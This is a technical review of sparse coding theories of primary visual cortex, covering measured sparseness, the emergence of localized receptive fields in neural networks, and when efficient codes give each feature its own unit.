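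Sparse coding matches the visual cortex less well on orientation tuning. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) tested several sparse coding algorithms, and all of them produced mostly sharply tuned units, whereas macaque cells spread fairly evenly from sharp to broad tuning. The most sharply tuned cells are still evidence for sparse coding. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, units that compete through sparse coding were more selective for orientation than units in a linear network or in one that applies a sigmoid to each unit separately. Some macaque cells seem to be more selective than those simpler networks allow.

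The theory does well on two other tests. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, simulated six kinds of abnormal visual rearing with three different sparse coding models and reproduced the changes seen in animals. The three models did about equally well, so the result supports adaptation to the visual input more than any particular form of sparseness. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, found that a single model also reproduces many of the effects that stimuli outside a cell's receptive field have on its response.

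### How many cells respond to an image?

Physiologists long recorded one cell at a time and inferred population sparseness from lifetime sparseness. Vinje and Gallant (2000) did this in awake animals and found that responses became sparser when the stimulus extended beyond the receptive field. Later studies found the same effect, and also found that a larger stimulus makes the responses of different cells less correlated. Competition between units should produce both effects. However, *Sparse coding model captures V1 population response statistics to natural movies* (Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues, 2013) points out that single-cell recording favors highly responsive cells, which would make the cortex look more active than it is.

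Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, avoided much of this bias by imaging nearly all the cells in a small area at once. Using a protein that fluoresces when a neuron is active, they recorded 1,225 neurons in one awake macaque and 982 in another. Each monkey held its gaze on a spot while 2,250 natural images appeared three times each, for one second at a time. On average, an image drove only 6.0 neurons in the first monkey and 4.1 in the second above half of their maximum response, which is just under 0.5 percent of the cells and about a tenth of what earlier measurements had implied.

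Tang and colleagues also report that the average neuron exceeded half its maximum response for just under 0.5 percent of the images, and they take this as confirmation that lifetime and population sparseness go together. But the two averages have to be equal, because both count the same entries in one table of neurons by images, one averaging over neurons and the other over images.

The figure of 0.5 percent also needs some care because it depends on the maximum over 2,250 images, which is an extreme value. A neuron with exponentially distributed responses has an intermediate score of 0.5 on the Vinje–Gallant measure. Its largest response out of $n$ will be about $\ln n$ times its mean, so the share of responses above half the maximum is roughly $e^{-(\ln n)/2} = 1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 2 percent for 2,250 images. By this measure, the macaque cells were therefore about four times as sparse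 as exponential ones, a real difference but a less dramatic one than the 0.5 percent figure alone makes it seem.

The few strongest responses carry a disproportionate share of the information about an image, but weaker responses also contribute. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which of the 2,250 images a monkey had seen. Using all responses, it was correct 54 percent of the time for one monkey and 38 percent for the other, compared with 0.04 percent for guessing. Using only the strongest 0.5 percent of responses, it still reached 28 and 21 percent. Removing those responses halved accuracy, and removing the top 5 percent reduced it almost to zero. However, the decoder needed the top 30 to 40 percent of responses to come within 1 percent of its best performance.

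Neural responses look much less sparse in the newest recordings. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, published in November 2026, builds a model of each neuron from electrode recordings in macaques and uses it to predict the neuron's responses to 1.2 million images. It classes a neuron as non-sparse if its responses are less skewed than an exponential distribution. In V1, 315 of 443 neurons (71 percent) are non-sparse, as are 168 of 205 in V4, a later visual area. Sparseness varies continuously across neurons, and those with a high resting firing rate tend to be the least sparse.

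The different measures can't explain the whole disagreement, since Tang's average cell was sparser than an exponential one and most of these cells are not. The recording methods probably contribute too. Tang and colleagues used calcium imaging, which tends to miss firing below about 10 impulses per second and so makes weak responses look like silence. They also imaged only layer two of the cortex, whereas the electrodes sampled cells at various depths. The 2026 figures, however, are based on predicted responses, whose skewness in V1 correlated only moderately (0.54) with that of the recorded responses.

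### The geometry of population activity

Another way to study a population code is to ask how many dimensions its activity occupies. Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 and applied a form of principal components analysis to the responses to natural scenes. The variance along the $n$-th component followed a power law,

$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ close to 1. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, which describes this result, reports a similar exponent for macaque V1, though from only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) extends this line of work to people.

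If the law held exactly with $\alpha = 1$ over 10,000 dimensions, the first ten would contain 30 percent of the variance and the first hundred 53 percent. A code that removed all pairwise redundancy and gave every dimension equal variance would have a flat spectrum, with 0.1 percent of the variance in the first ten dimensions. So the cortex neither whitens its input completely nor compresses the images into a handful of dimensions.

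The power law alone doesn't show whether the code is sparse. Rotating the activity space changes how sparse the activity is but leaves all the $\lambda_n$ unchanged, so a population of highly selective cells can have the same spectrum as a population of thoroughly mixed ones.

*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (2026) provides more direct evidence that many neurons contribute. It analyzes 17,631 to 21,469 V1 neurons in each of five mice that viewed gratings tilted by 43 to 47 degrees. Information about whether the tilt was in the lower or upper half of that range kept increasing as the analysis included more neurons. However, telling such similar gratings apart is an unusual test, and a code could be sparse for natural scenes while still using thousands of neurons for such fine distinctions.

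### Is sparseness what the cortex optimizes?

Selective cells are silent most of the time, whatever the reason for their selectivity. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) therefore argued in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* that high sparseness proves little, and that one should look at how sparseness changes.

Their argument depends on competition between units. In an overcomplete code, units must inhibit one another to settle on a sparse description of the image, so weakening the recurrent connections should make the code less sparse. Berkes and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated sparse coding network. They also found that the network's activity became sparser as it learned.

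They tested the prediction about learning on 15 ferrets aged from about 29 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days, when they are adults. Each ferret watched scenes from a movie while 16 electrodes recorded from V1. Sparseness fell with age on all three measures, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79, and the neurons became more dependent on one another.

To test the prediction about inhibition, the researchers recorded 39 units in three rats, both awake and under four levels of isoflurane. This anesthetic disrupts recurrent and top-down signals in the cortex more than it disrupts the cortex's visual input. According to the theory, sparseness should have dropped under anesthesia, but it increased on every measure.

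Isoflurane also lowers firing rates, which could confound the anesthesia result. For example, subtracting 1 from each of the rates (5, 1, 1, 1) raises the Vinje–Gallant score from 0.57 to 1 without changing selectivity. But Berkes and colleagues also used a count of active neurons, which they consider immune to such shifts, and this rose too. *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* (2020) reports sparse responses in mouse V1, but the mice were under anesthesia, which may have contributed to the sparseness.

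Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, replied to the ferret experiment. In their spiking network, the target firing rate and other fixed settings determine how sparse the mature code will be. If the network starts with high thresholds and strong inhibition, its initial activity is sparser than the mature code, so sparseness falls while the receptive fields become localized and oriented. If it starts with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition, sparseness rises to nearly the same final level. Zylberberg and DeWeese also got both trends from the 1996 model by changing only the size of the initial random basis functions.

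The reply shows that the ferret data don't refute sparse coding. But if sparseness can either increase or decrease during development, the theory makes no prediction about development unless somebody measures the starting conditions. The argument from starting conditions also can't explain the anesthesia result, which compares different states of the same adult cortex.

### The cost of impulses

A separate argument for sparse coding is that the brain's energy supply limits how many neurons can be active at once. Impulses, and the currents they cause in receiving cells, are among the processes that use the most energy in the brain. Attwell and Laughlin (2001) provide the standard energy budget. Lennie (2003) used the energy each impulse requires to estimate how much activity the cortex can sustain, and concluded, as Tang and colleagues summarize it, that fewer than 1 percent of neurons in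 any area should be substantially active at once.

If the energy supply allows an average of $\bar r$ impulses per second per neuron, and an active neuron fires at rate $R$, then at most a fraction $\bar r/R$ of neurons can be active at once. For example, an average of 0.5 impulses per second and an active rate of 50 would give 1 percent. The estimate agrees with the macaque imaging data, but "substantially active" and "above half the maximum" are different criteria, and the close match may be partly luck.

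An energy limit restricts the average firing rate, but it doesn't require the sparsest possible code. An exponential distribution of rates conveys the most information at a fixed average rate, and in that distribution weak and moderate responses also carry information. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites earlier findings of approximately exponential impulse counts in visual cortex, and concludes that the code is distributed rather than strongly sparse.

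The form of the sparseness penalty affects how much energy the code uses. Rehn and Sommer converted the activities of their two networks into random impulse trains and asked how many impulses an ideal observer would need to recognize one image patch among 80, 160 or 320. The network with a limit on active units needed almost ten times fewer impulses than the 1996 model. A separate group of theories addresses whether cells with a single feature are the most efficient way to meet an energy limit.

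### How much redundancy does orientation remove?

If the visual cortex is optimized for efficient coding, oriented receptive fields should make the code noticeably more efficient. Eichhorn and colleagues measured the gain and found it very small. They compared the filters of independent component analysis (ICA) with other filters that decorrelate the pixels, including a randomly chosen set with no recognizable structure. On 7×7 patches of gray images, the random set already removed 3.13 bits of redundancy per component. The table shows how much more redundancy the structured filters removed, along with the improvement in log loss, which measures how well a probability model built on the filters fits the images.

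| Model | Further redundancy removed (bits per component) | Improvement in log loss (bits per component) |
|---|---|---|
| Center-surround filters (ZCA) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Principal components | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Oriented filters (ICA) | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Spherically symmetric model | not applicable | 0.29 |

The oriented filters accounted for only 2.4 percent of the total reduction in redundancy, or 3.2 percent with color images. Larger patches made little difference. Lewicki and Olshausen had found a larger gain, which Eichhorn and colleagues put at 15 to 20 percent over traditional basis functions. Eichhorn and colleagues argue that this gain can't be used for the comparison because filtering the photographs had already removed much of the pairwise redundancy.

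The most damaging result is in the last row of the table, where the spherically symmetric model fits natural images much better than ICA does, with only two parameters. This model gives the same probability to every rotation of the whitened data, so the shape of the filters doesn't affect its fit. It likely does better because most filters respond strongly to a high-contrast patch and weakly to a low-contrast one, which makes their outputs far from independent whichever way the filters point. Dividing each response by the overall activity captures this dependence, and neurons in the early visual system appear to do something similar.

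Defenders of sparse coding can answer that redundancy is the wrong measure, because V1 does not need to compress the image. Barlow himself later spoke of exploiting redundancy rather than reducing it. A large change in sparseness can also make little difference in bits. Changing a unit's responses from a Gaussian to a Laplacian distribution with the same variance raises excess kurtosis from 0 to 3 but lowers their entropy by only 0.10 bits. A gain of 0.08 bits may therefore accompany a considerable change in sparseness. Moreover, Eichhorn and colleagues tested linear filters, whereas Olshausen and Field proposed that V1 uses an overcomplete code whose units respond nonlinearly.

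Eichhorn and colleagues agree that statistical structure beyond pairwise correlations matters for perception even if it amounts to few bits, and that vision exists to predict things that matter for behavior, not to preserve pixels. But they looked for a measure by which ICA would have a large advantage and didn't find one. Image patches they generated from the ICA model looked no more natural than patches from the random filters. When they fixed the reconstruction error, principal components needed up to 1 bit per component less than ICA. The impulses saved in Rehn and Sommer's experiment don't show an advantage of orientation either, since both of their networks had oriented units. To show one, researchers would have to compare oriented and unoriented codes by the number of impulses they need, or by their usefulness for a task such as judging the three-dimensional shape of an object, which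 Eichhorn and colleagues suggest as a better test.

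## Can localized receptive fields arise without a sparseness objective?

Image classifiers learn localized, oriented filters even though nothing in their loss function rewards sparse activity. The best-known example is AlexNet, a 2012 network whose first layer has 96 filters of 11×11 pixels. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* describes these filters as oriented edge and frequency detectors alongside color-opponent blobs, all learned purely by minimizing the classification loss.

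AlexNet is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small filters across the whole image. Some of the filters' localization therefore comes from the architecture, which confines each filter to an 11×11 window. But many of the filters are also localized within that window, as well as oriented and bandpass, even though the architecture would allow them to fill it with a wave, as principal components do.

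### The first layer of image classifiers

Gabor-like filters also appear in networks other than AlexNet. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, report that the first layer of every vision model they examined consists mostly of color-contrast detectors and Gabor filters. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) likewise describes Gabor-like first layers as known to occur in a wide range of settings. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), however, networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, learned color-opponent patches instead of oriented filters. On a measure of how Gabor-like the filters were, those from ordinary training scored 1.99 and those with random initial weights scored 1.73, a small difference compared with the variation between filters.

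The outputs of these filters also become heavy-tailed during training. Ricci and colleagues tracked the excess kurtosis of first-layer outputs in three networks learning to classify ImageNet photographs. It started near zero, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps and then leveled off. AlexNet's Gabor filters formed during this rise. We can't infer from the timing which caused which, because any edge filter applied to photographs has heavy-tailed outputs, however it was produced.

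Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, give two reasons to doubt that classifiers learn such filters because they need them to recognize objects. When they froze the first layer at its random initial weights and trained the rest of the network, performance hardly changed. They also trained networks on random labels, which carry no information about objects, and the first layer became sensitive to nearly the same spatial frequencies as with true labels (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96).

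To explain this, they solved a simplified linear network. Let $\lambda_i$ be the typical size of principal component $i$ in the training patches. After $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the sensitivity of the first layer to that component is

$$e_i \propto \frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

Early in training this is roughly proportional to $\lambda_i$, so the layer responds mainly to coarse patterns. Late in training it approaches $1/\lambda_i$, which is whitening. The strongest components reach this limit first, so a network whose training stops at a finite time has whitened the coarse patterns but not the fine ones. The formula fits real classifiers well. In their first layers, outputs 10 pixels apart had a correlation of around 0.2, compared with more than 0.5 for the raw colors.

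Ordinary training thus removes some redundancy without an explicit term for it in the objective. But rotating the filters never changes the measure of sensitivity, so, like Bell and Sejnowski's whitening condition, it can't distinguish waves from edge detectors. To explain localization, we need statistics beyond pairwise correlations and a network whose architecture doesn't already limit each unit to a small window of the input.

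### A task that produces localized fields

In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a fully connected network, in which every hidden unit receives every pixel, to distinguish two classes of artificial 28×28-pixel images. The classes differed only in correlation length, the distance over which pixel values tend to agree. The correlation lengths were 2.8 and 5.6 pixels.

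To make an image, they drew smooth Gaussian noise $z$ and passed each pixel through a saturating function $\psi$:

$$x_{ij} = \frac{\psi(g z_{ij})}{Z(g)}$$

where $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. With a small gain $g$, the function is almost linear and the image remains Gaussian. With a large gain, most pixels end up near one of two extreme values, and the image consists of light and dark regions with sharp borders.

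They measured localization by the inverse participation ratio of a unit's weights,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

It equals 1 if a single weight is non-zero, 0.05 if 20 weights share the load equally, and about 0.001 if all 784 do.

The network had 100 hidden units and reached more than 98 percent accuracy. About half the units, those that detected the longer correlations, developed localized receptive fields that together covered the image. The other half detected the shorter correlations and had weights made up of a few high-frequency waves. A convolutional network trained on a one-dimensional version of the task learned filters that closely resembled the localized fields. The correct answer doesn't depend on position in the image, so the location of a unit's field in this network is arbitrary and isn't a sign that the unit represents something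 about that place.

As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced each class with Gaussian images that had the same covariance. They matched the covariance of the saturated images rather than that of the original noise, because saturation slightly changes the correlations between pixels. The network was only slightly less accurate on the Gaussian images, and its units again split evenly between long and short correlations, but no localized fields appeared. All the weights became combinations of waves, and the participation ratio stayed near zero throughout training.

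Ingrosso and Goldt used a simplified model with one unit to isolate the input statistic responsible for localization. Some terms in the model's learning equation depend on the covariance, and others depend on the fourth-order cumulant, which measures how groups of four pixels vary together beyond what their pairwise correlations imply. The cumulant is zero for Gaussian inputs. With both groups of terms, the unit's field became more localized as the gain increased. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted the cumulant terms, the field remained spread out at every gain.

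The units that became localized did not become sparse. Early in training, the sum of a unit's weighted inputs had a roughly Gaussian distribution, with excess kurtosis near zero. As the weights localized, the excess kurtosis fell below zero, so the distribution had lighter tails than a Gaussian. In Olshausen and Field's model, by contrast, learning increased kurtosis.

Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that fully connected networks don't develop localized receptive fields when they learn to classify ordinary photographs, unless researchers add something like pruning (removing weak connections) or elaborate regularization. Too little data may be part of the reason, because estimating fourth-order statistics takes many samples. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in networks trained on spoken digits.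 Without regularization, each unit's input weights stayed spread across the frequency channels. An L1 penalty produced frequency-selective fields, but they were broad and overlapping.

### How one unit's weights become localized

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out the mechanism for a single unit with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$. The unit should output 1 for images with long correlations and 0 for those with short ones, and gradient descent reduces its squared error. The images are one-dimensional, with unit variance at every position. Their statistics don't change if one shifts an image or flips its sign, and distant positions are nearly independent. Early in training, the weights then follow

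$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt} = \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w^T\Sigma_1 w}}\right) - (\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w$$

where $\tau$ is the learning rate, $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the covariance matrices of the long- and short-correlation classes, and $\varphi$ acts on each position separately.

The argument of $\varphi$ at position $i$, written $a_i$, is the correlation between input $i$ and the unit's total weighted input. $\varphi(a_i)$ is the average of input $i$ over the long-correlation images that activate the unit. The weights therefore grow towards the average image that activates the unit, while the second term shrinks them. Doubling all the weights doubles the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so the first term determines the shape of the weights and the second limits their size. Lufkin and colleagues call $\varphi$ the amplifier.

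Multiplying by $\Sigma_1$ averages the weights over a neighborhood, so $a_i$ is large where the weights around position $i$ are large and have the same sign. The outcome depends on how strongly the amplifier favors such neighborhoods. Its formula is

$$\varphi(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[X\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt2}\,\frac{a}{\sqrt{1-a^2}}\right)\right]$$

where $X$ is the value at a single position and erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The distribution of single pixel values is all that enters it. For Gaussian pixels the expectation works out to exactly $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,a$, a straight line. The table compares this with pixels that take only the values +1 and −1, and with pixels that follow a Laplacian distribution.

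| Pixel values | Excess kurtosis | $\varphi(0.2)$ | $\varphi(0.5)$ | $\varphi(0.8)$ | $\varphi(0.8)/\varphi(0.2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only +1 and −1 | −2 | 0.162 | 0.436 | 0.818 | 5.1 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.160 | 0.399 | 0.638 | 4.0 |
| Laplacian | 3 | 0.157 | 0.366 | 0.554 | 3.5 |

With two-valued pixels, the push on a neighborhood's weights grows super-linearly with its correlation with the unit, so a correlation four times as large produces a push 5.1 times as large. Random initial weights always favor some neighborhood slightly, and super-linear growth increases that advantage. The shrinking term is linear and doesn't offset the advantage, so the weights at other positions decay until only one bump remains. With Laplacian pixels, the push grows sub-linearly, which limits the advantage of the leading neighborhoods and lets the weights spread out.

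For small $a$ and excess kurtosis $k$, the amplifier is approximately

$$\varphi(a) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left(a - \frac{k}{6}a^3\right)$$

so negative excess kurtosis makes growth super-linear and positive excess kurtosis makes it sub-linear. Lufkin and colleagues accordingly predict that the unit will learn a localized field if the excess kurtosis of the pixel values is sufficiently negative, and won't if it is sufficiently positive. Near zero the approximation can't decide, because the amplifier may be sub-linear for small $a$ and super-linear for large.

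The linear case explains the waves in the Gaussian control experiment. Both covariance matrices merely rescale a wave of frequency $k$, by factors $\lambda_0(k)$ and $\lambda_1(k)$. With a straight-line amplifier, the amplitude of that wave in the weights grows at a rate proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\lambda_1(k)}{s} - \lambda_0(k) - \lambda_1(k), \qquad s = \sqrt{w^T\Sigma_1 w}$$

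When learning stops, this rate must be zero for every wave that remains. Since $s$ is the same for all of them, only waves with the same ratio of $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_0$ can remain together. In general that leaves a single frequency, so the receptive field is a sinusoid.

### Testing the prediction

Lufkin and colleagues trained the single unit on two families of inputs whose kurtosis they could vary, with 30 random starts for each setting. The participation ratio was close to 1 when excess kurtosis was negative and nearly zero when it was positive. The two families gave very similar curves and the starting weights made almost no difference, which supports the view that the distribution of pixel values controls the outcome.

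A stricter test was whether the equation could predict where the field would form. The test used the Ising model, a standard model from physics in which each position is +1 or −1 and tends to agree with its neighbors, and compared the equation's solution with a real unit trained from the same starting weights. The two peaks were at exactly the same position in 26 of 28 runs and far apart in the other two. This agreement is impressive because the derivation assumes that no single input dominates the sum, which is no longer true once the weights have localized. The competition between neighborhoods must usually be settled before then. The equation predicts the final shape less accurately, with flatter bumps than those of the trained unit.

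The prediction also held for networks with ten hidden units and fixed output weights. Their fields were sharply localized when the inputs had an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and looked like low-frequency waves when it was 3.28. The results were less uniform when the output weights were also trained. Three of the four fields shown from one such network, trained on inputs with an excess kurtosis of −1.17, were localized, and the fourth was a wave.

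The most surprising prediction concerns elliptical distributions, for which the surfaces of equal probability are ellipsoids. The Gaussian is one example, but others have much heavier tails. For all of them, symmetry makes the average activating input exactly proportional to $\Sigma_1w$, so the amplifier is effectively linear and the field should be a sinusoid. Lufkin and colleagues trained the unit on three non-Gaussian examples. In each case a sinusoid fitted the learned weights with an error of less than 10 percent. (In one case the sinusoid had frequency zero, which makes it a constant.)

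One of the three was a 40-dimensional Student distribution with three degrees of freedom. Any weighted sum of its inputs has infinite kurtosis, so the unit's responses were maximally sparse by Field's measure, but its receptive field covered the whole input. In Ingrosso and Goldt's experiment, units with light-tailed inputs had localized fields. Heavy-tailed responses are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for localization in these networks.

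### From idealized data to photographs

It is less clear that the same mechanism operates in AlexNet. Lufkin and colleagues' units never became selective for orientation or phase, so the theory explains why a field is small but not why it detects edges. Their network also needs inputs with negative excess kurtosis to develop localized fields, whereas ICA searches for any departure from a Gaussian distribution. When Lufkin and colleagues ran ICA on inputs whose pixel values had a strongly positive excess kurtosis of 7.66, it still found localized fields.

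Photographs may fall on either side of the theory's criterion, depending on how researchers prepare them. The outputs of Bell and Sejnowski's ZCA filters, which are close to whitened pixel values, had clearly positive excess kurtosis, so by that criterion a network trained on such images shouldn't learn localized fields. Raw pixel values lie between black and white and may have a flatter distribution. Even so, AlexNet's first-layer outputs became more heavy-tailed as its filters formed, while those in Ingrosso and Goldt's network became less so. This difference suggests that localization in real classifiers has a different immediate cause, even if both cases depend on statistics beyond pairwise correlations.

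In Eichhorn and colleagues' comparison, a spherically symmetric model fitted whitened image patches better than ICA did. This model corresponds to an elliptical distribution of the original pixels. If photographs followed the model exactly, this network would learn only waves, as in the elliptical result, and ICA would have no preferred filters. Localized filters must therefore come from image structure that the model does not capture.

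### Many learning rules, similar fields

For photographs, a more direct account comes from Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when the cells on both sides of it are active together. Brito and Gerstner consider rules of the form

$$\Delta w \propto x\,f(w\cdot x)$$

where $f$ combines two things, the unit's response to its input and the effect of that response on its connections.

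Sparse coding with one unit reduces to a rule of this kind. Minimizing the objective for a given image gives the unit a threshold-like response $y = g(w\cdot x)$, where the sparseness penalty determines the shape of $g$. The learning step is then $\Delta w \propto xy - wy^2$. The last term only rescales the weights, which leaves the Hebbian rule with $f = g$. ICA leads to the same form, but with a linear unit and a nonlinear learning rule. Realistic models of spiking cells and their synapses also lead to this form.

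Each such rule moves the weights towards values that maximize the average of $F(w\cdot x)$, where $F$ is the integral of $f$. For example, $f(u) = u^3$ gives $F(u) = u^4/4$. If outputs have unit variance, the average of this $F$ is 0.75 for a Gaussian output and 1.5 for a Laplacian one, so the rule tends to produce filters with heavy-tailed outputs. On whitened photographs, these filters are localized edge detectors.

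Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions on whitened photographs. Seven of them, including those that correspond to ICA and to three versions of sparse coding, produced localized, oriented fields. Reversing the sign of any of the seven produced random-looking patterns, because the rule then favored the least heavy-tailed outputs. The other three functions gave no oriented fields. One was linear, so it could only use differences in variance, which whitening had removed. The remaining two were symmetric, with $f(u) = f(-u)$, and gave localized fields without orientation.

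A single unit was enough for these results, with no other units to compete with and no limit on how often it fired. In networks of 50 and 1,000 units, competition made the units spread out over different positions, orientations and shapes. It also helped localize the fields when the photographs were not fully whitened. With Olshausen and Field's original filtering, four units learned extended fields like principal components, and more localized fields appeared only in the larger networks.

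This work removes only part of the sparseness objective. Brito and Gerstner show that population sparseness, the particular penalty, and the overcomplete set of units are unnecessary. But a rule that favors heavy-tailed outputs still favors lifetime sparseness, whether or not its designer intended this. Ingrosso and Goldt's network is a stronger counterexample because its localized units don't have heavy-tailed inputs, but that result comes from artificial images.

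Localized receptive fields alone are poor evidence that a system optimizes sparseness, because classification, several kinds of synaptic learning and ICA also produce them. Such fields can even be derived without learning from data. *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) obtains them from a theory of how an idealized visual system should respond.

The detailed shapes of the fields also don't establish whether a sparseness objective is needed. Brito and Gerstner found that changing the number of units or the filtering of the photographs could alter the range of shapes more than changing the learning rule did. This weakens the evidence from comparisons with macaque cells, which favored a limit on the number of active units over a smooth penalty, unless the competing models also match the cortex in size and input.

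## When does an efficient code give each feature its own unit?

Localization alone doesn't make a unit feature-tuned, because a unit with a small receptive field can still respond to two unrelated features within that field. Whether an efficient code gives each feature its own unit depends on what the code economizes, how often the features occur and how many units there are. A code for two features is enough to show how these factors interact.

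### Turning a code by 45 degrees

Suppose that each of two features has strength 1 when present and 0 when absent, and that each is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. With two units, the simplest code sets each unit's activity to the strength of one feature, $(f_1, f_2)$. Turning this code by 45 degrees gives the activities

$$\frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \frac{f_1-f_2}{\sqrt2}$$

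Both units now respond to both features. The turned code loses no information, because turning it back recovers $f_1$ and $f_2$ exactly.

A penalty on squared activity averages $2p$ for both codes and for every other rotation, but an L1 penalty depends on the rotation. For the aligned code, the L1 penalty is 1 for each feature present, which again averages $2p$. For the turned code, it is $\sqrt2$ whenever at least one feature is present, because a single feature activates both units at $1/\sqrt2$, while both features together activate only the first unit, at $\sqrt2$. At least one feature is present with probability $p(2-p)$, so the turned code's average penalty is $\sqrt2\,p(2-p)$. The aligned code's average is therefore lower only if $p$ is below $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.59.

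Above that value the features usually occur together, and representing the pair with one unit gives a lower L1 penalty. An L1 penalty can thus favor mixed units when features are common, or when they are continuous quantities that are rarely near zero. For two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the penalty averages 1 for the aligned code and 0.94 for the turned one. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, tried L1 penalties of various strengths on networks with evenly distributed factors, and the units stayed mixed. When the network had to represent six mutually exclusive categories instead, an L1 penalty gave each unit a single category.

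### Non-negative activity

In the turned code, the second unit's activity is negative when only the second feature is present. The L1 cost does not penalize the sign, but a firing rate or the output of a ReLU cannot be negative. Adding a constant $1/\sqrt2$ to that unit's activity removes the negative values, but the unit is then active even when both features are absent. Its average squared activity rises by exactly 1/2, whatever the value of $p$. The aligned code needs no such constant because its activities are never negative.

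| $p$ | L1 cost, aligned | L1 cost, turned | Squared cost, aligned or turned | Squared cost, turned and non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 2.10 |

Whittington and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They consider independent factors $e_k$ with mean 0, variance $\sigma^2$ and values between $-a$ and $a$, and a linear code $z = Me + b$ whose activities may not be negative. The total variance of the units is fixed at $C$, so that the code can't save energy by falling silent. Because the factors are independent, they sometimes all take their least favorable values at once, and the bias of unit $j$ has to cover that case. It must be at least $a\sum_k |M_{jk}|$. With the smallest permitted biases, the average energy is

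$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = \left(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right)C + a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}|$$

The first term is the same for every code. The second term is zero only if no unit has weights on two factors. For example, a unit with weights 0.8 and −0.6 needs a bias of $1.4a$, which adds $1.96a^2$ to the energy. If two units each have one of these weights instead, they need biases of $0.8a$ and $0.6a$, which together add only $a^2$.

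A second theorem covers networks whose input is an orthogonal mixture of the factors. If a linear readout of fixed strength must reproduce that input, the non-negative linear code that uses the least energy again has one factor per unit. In simulations with six mixed factors, Whittington and colleagues found that units separated the factors only when activity had to be non-negative and both activity and weights were penalized. In deeper networks whose inputs were a nonlinear function of the factors, only the later layers separated them.

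The theory has also been applied to cells that help rodents navigate. If objects' positions differ between environments, an animal's location and its position relative to an object are independent, and the model represents them in separate groups of units. These groups resemble grid cells and object-vector cells, which *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) also cites as examples of such separation.

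The second theorem holds only for linear codes. Whittington and colleagues added this assumption after Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted an error in the published proof, and they gave a nonlinear counterexample. In it, two factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 are rotated by 45 degrees to give $u$ and $v$, and four units represent the positive and negative parts of $u$ and $v$. No unit needs a bias, and the average energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with an equally strong readout, yet every unit responds to both factors. The energy is again the same for every rotation, because $u^2+v^2 = e_1^2+e_2^2$, so splitting the original factors $e_1$ and $e_2$ in the same way would not reduce it.

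This tie can still break when the features are rare and either present or absent. The aligned code then needs only two units, whereas the turned code needs a third for the negative part of $f_1-f_2$ and has 50 percent more squared weight in its readout. A penalty on weights would therefore favor the aligned code.

### Range matters more than independence

Real features are seldom independent. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed that dependent features can still get separate units, depending on which of their extreme values occur together. These combinations determine the bias that a mixed unit needs.

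Suppose two uncorrelated sources each range from −1 to 1. A code could use a mixed unit that adds them or two separate units that each represent one source. The separate units each need a bias of 1, for a total penalty of $1^2+1^2 = 2$. If both sources sometimes equal −1 together, the mixed unit needs a bias of 2, for a penalty of 4. If the sum of the sources never falls below −1.2, the mixed unit needs a bias of only 1.2, and its penalty of 1.44 is lower than that of the separate units. The two codes have equal penalties when the lowest sum is $-\sqrt2$.

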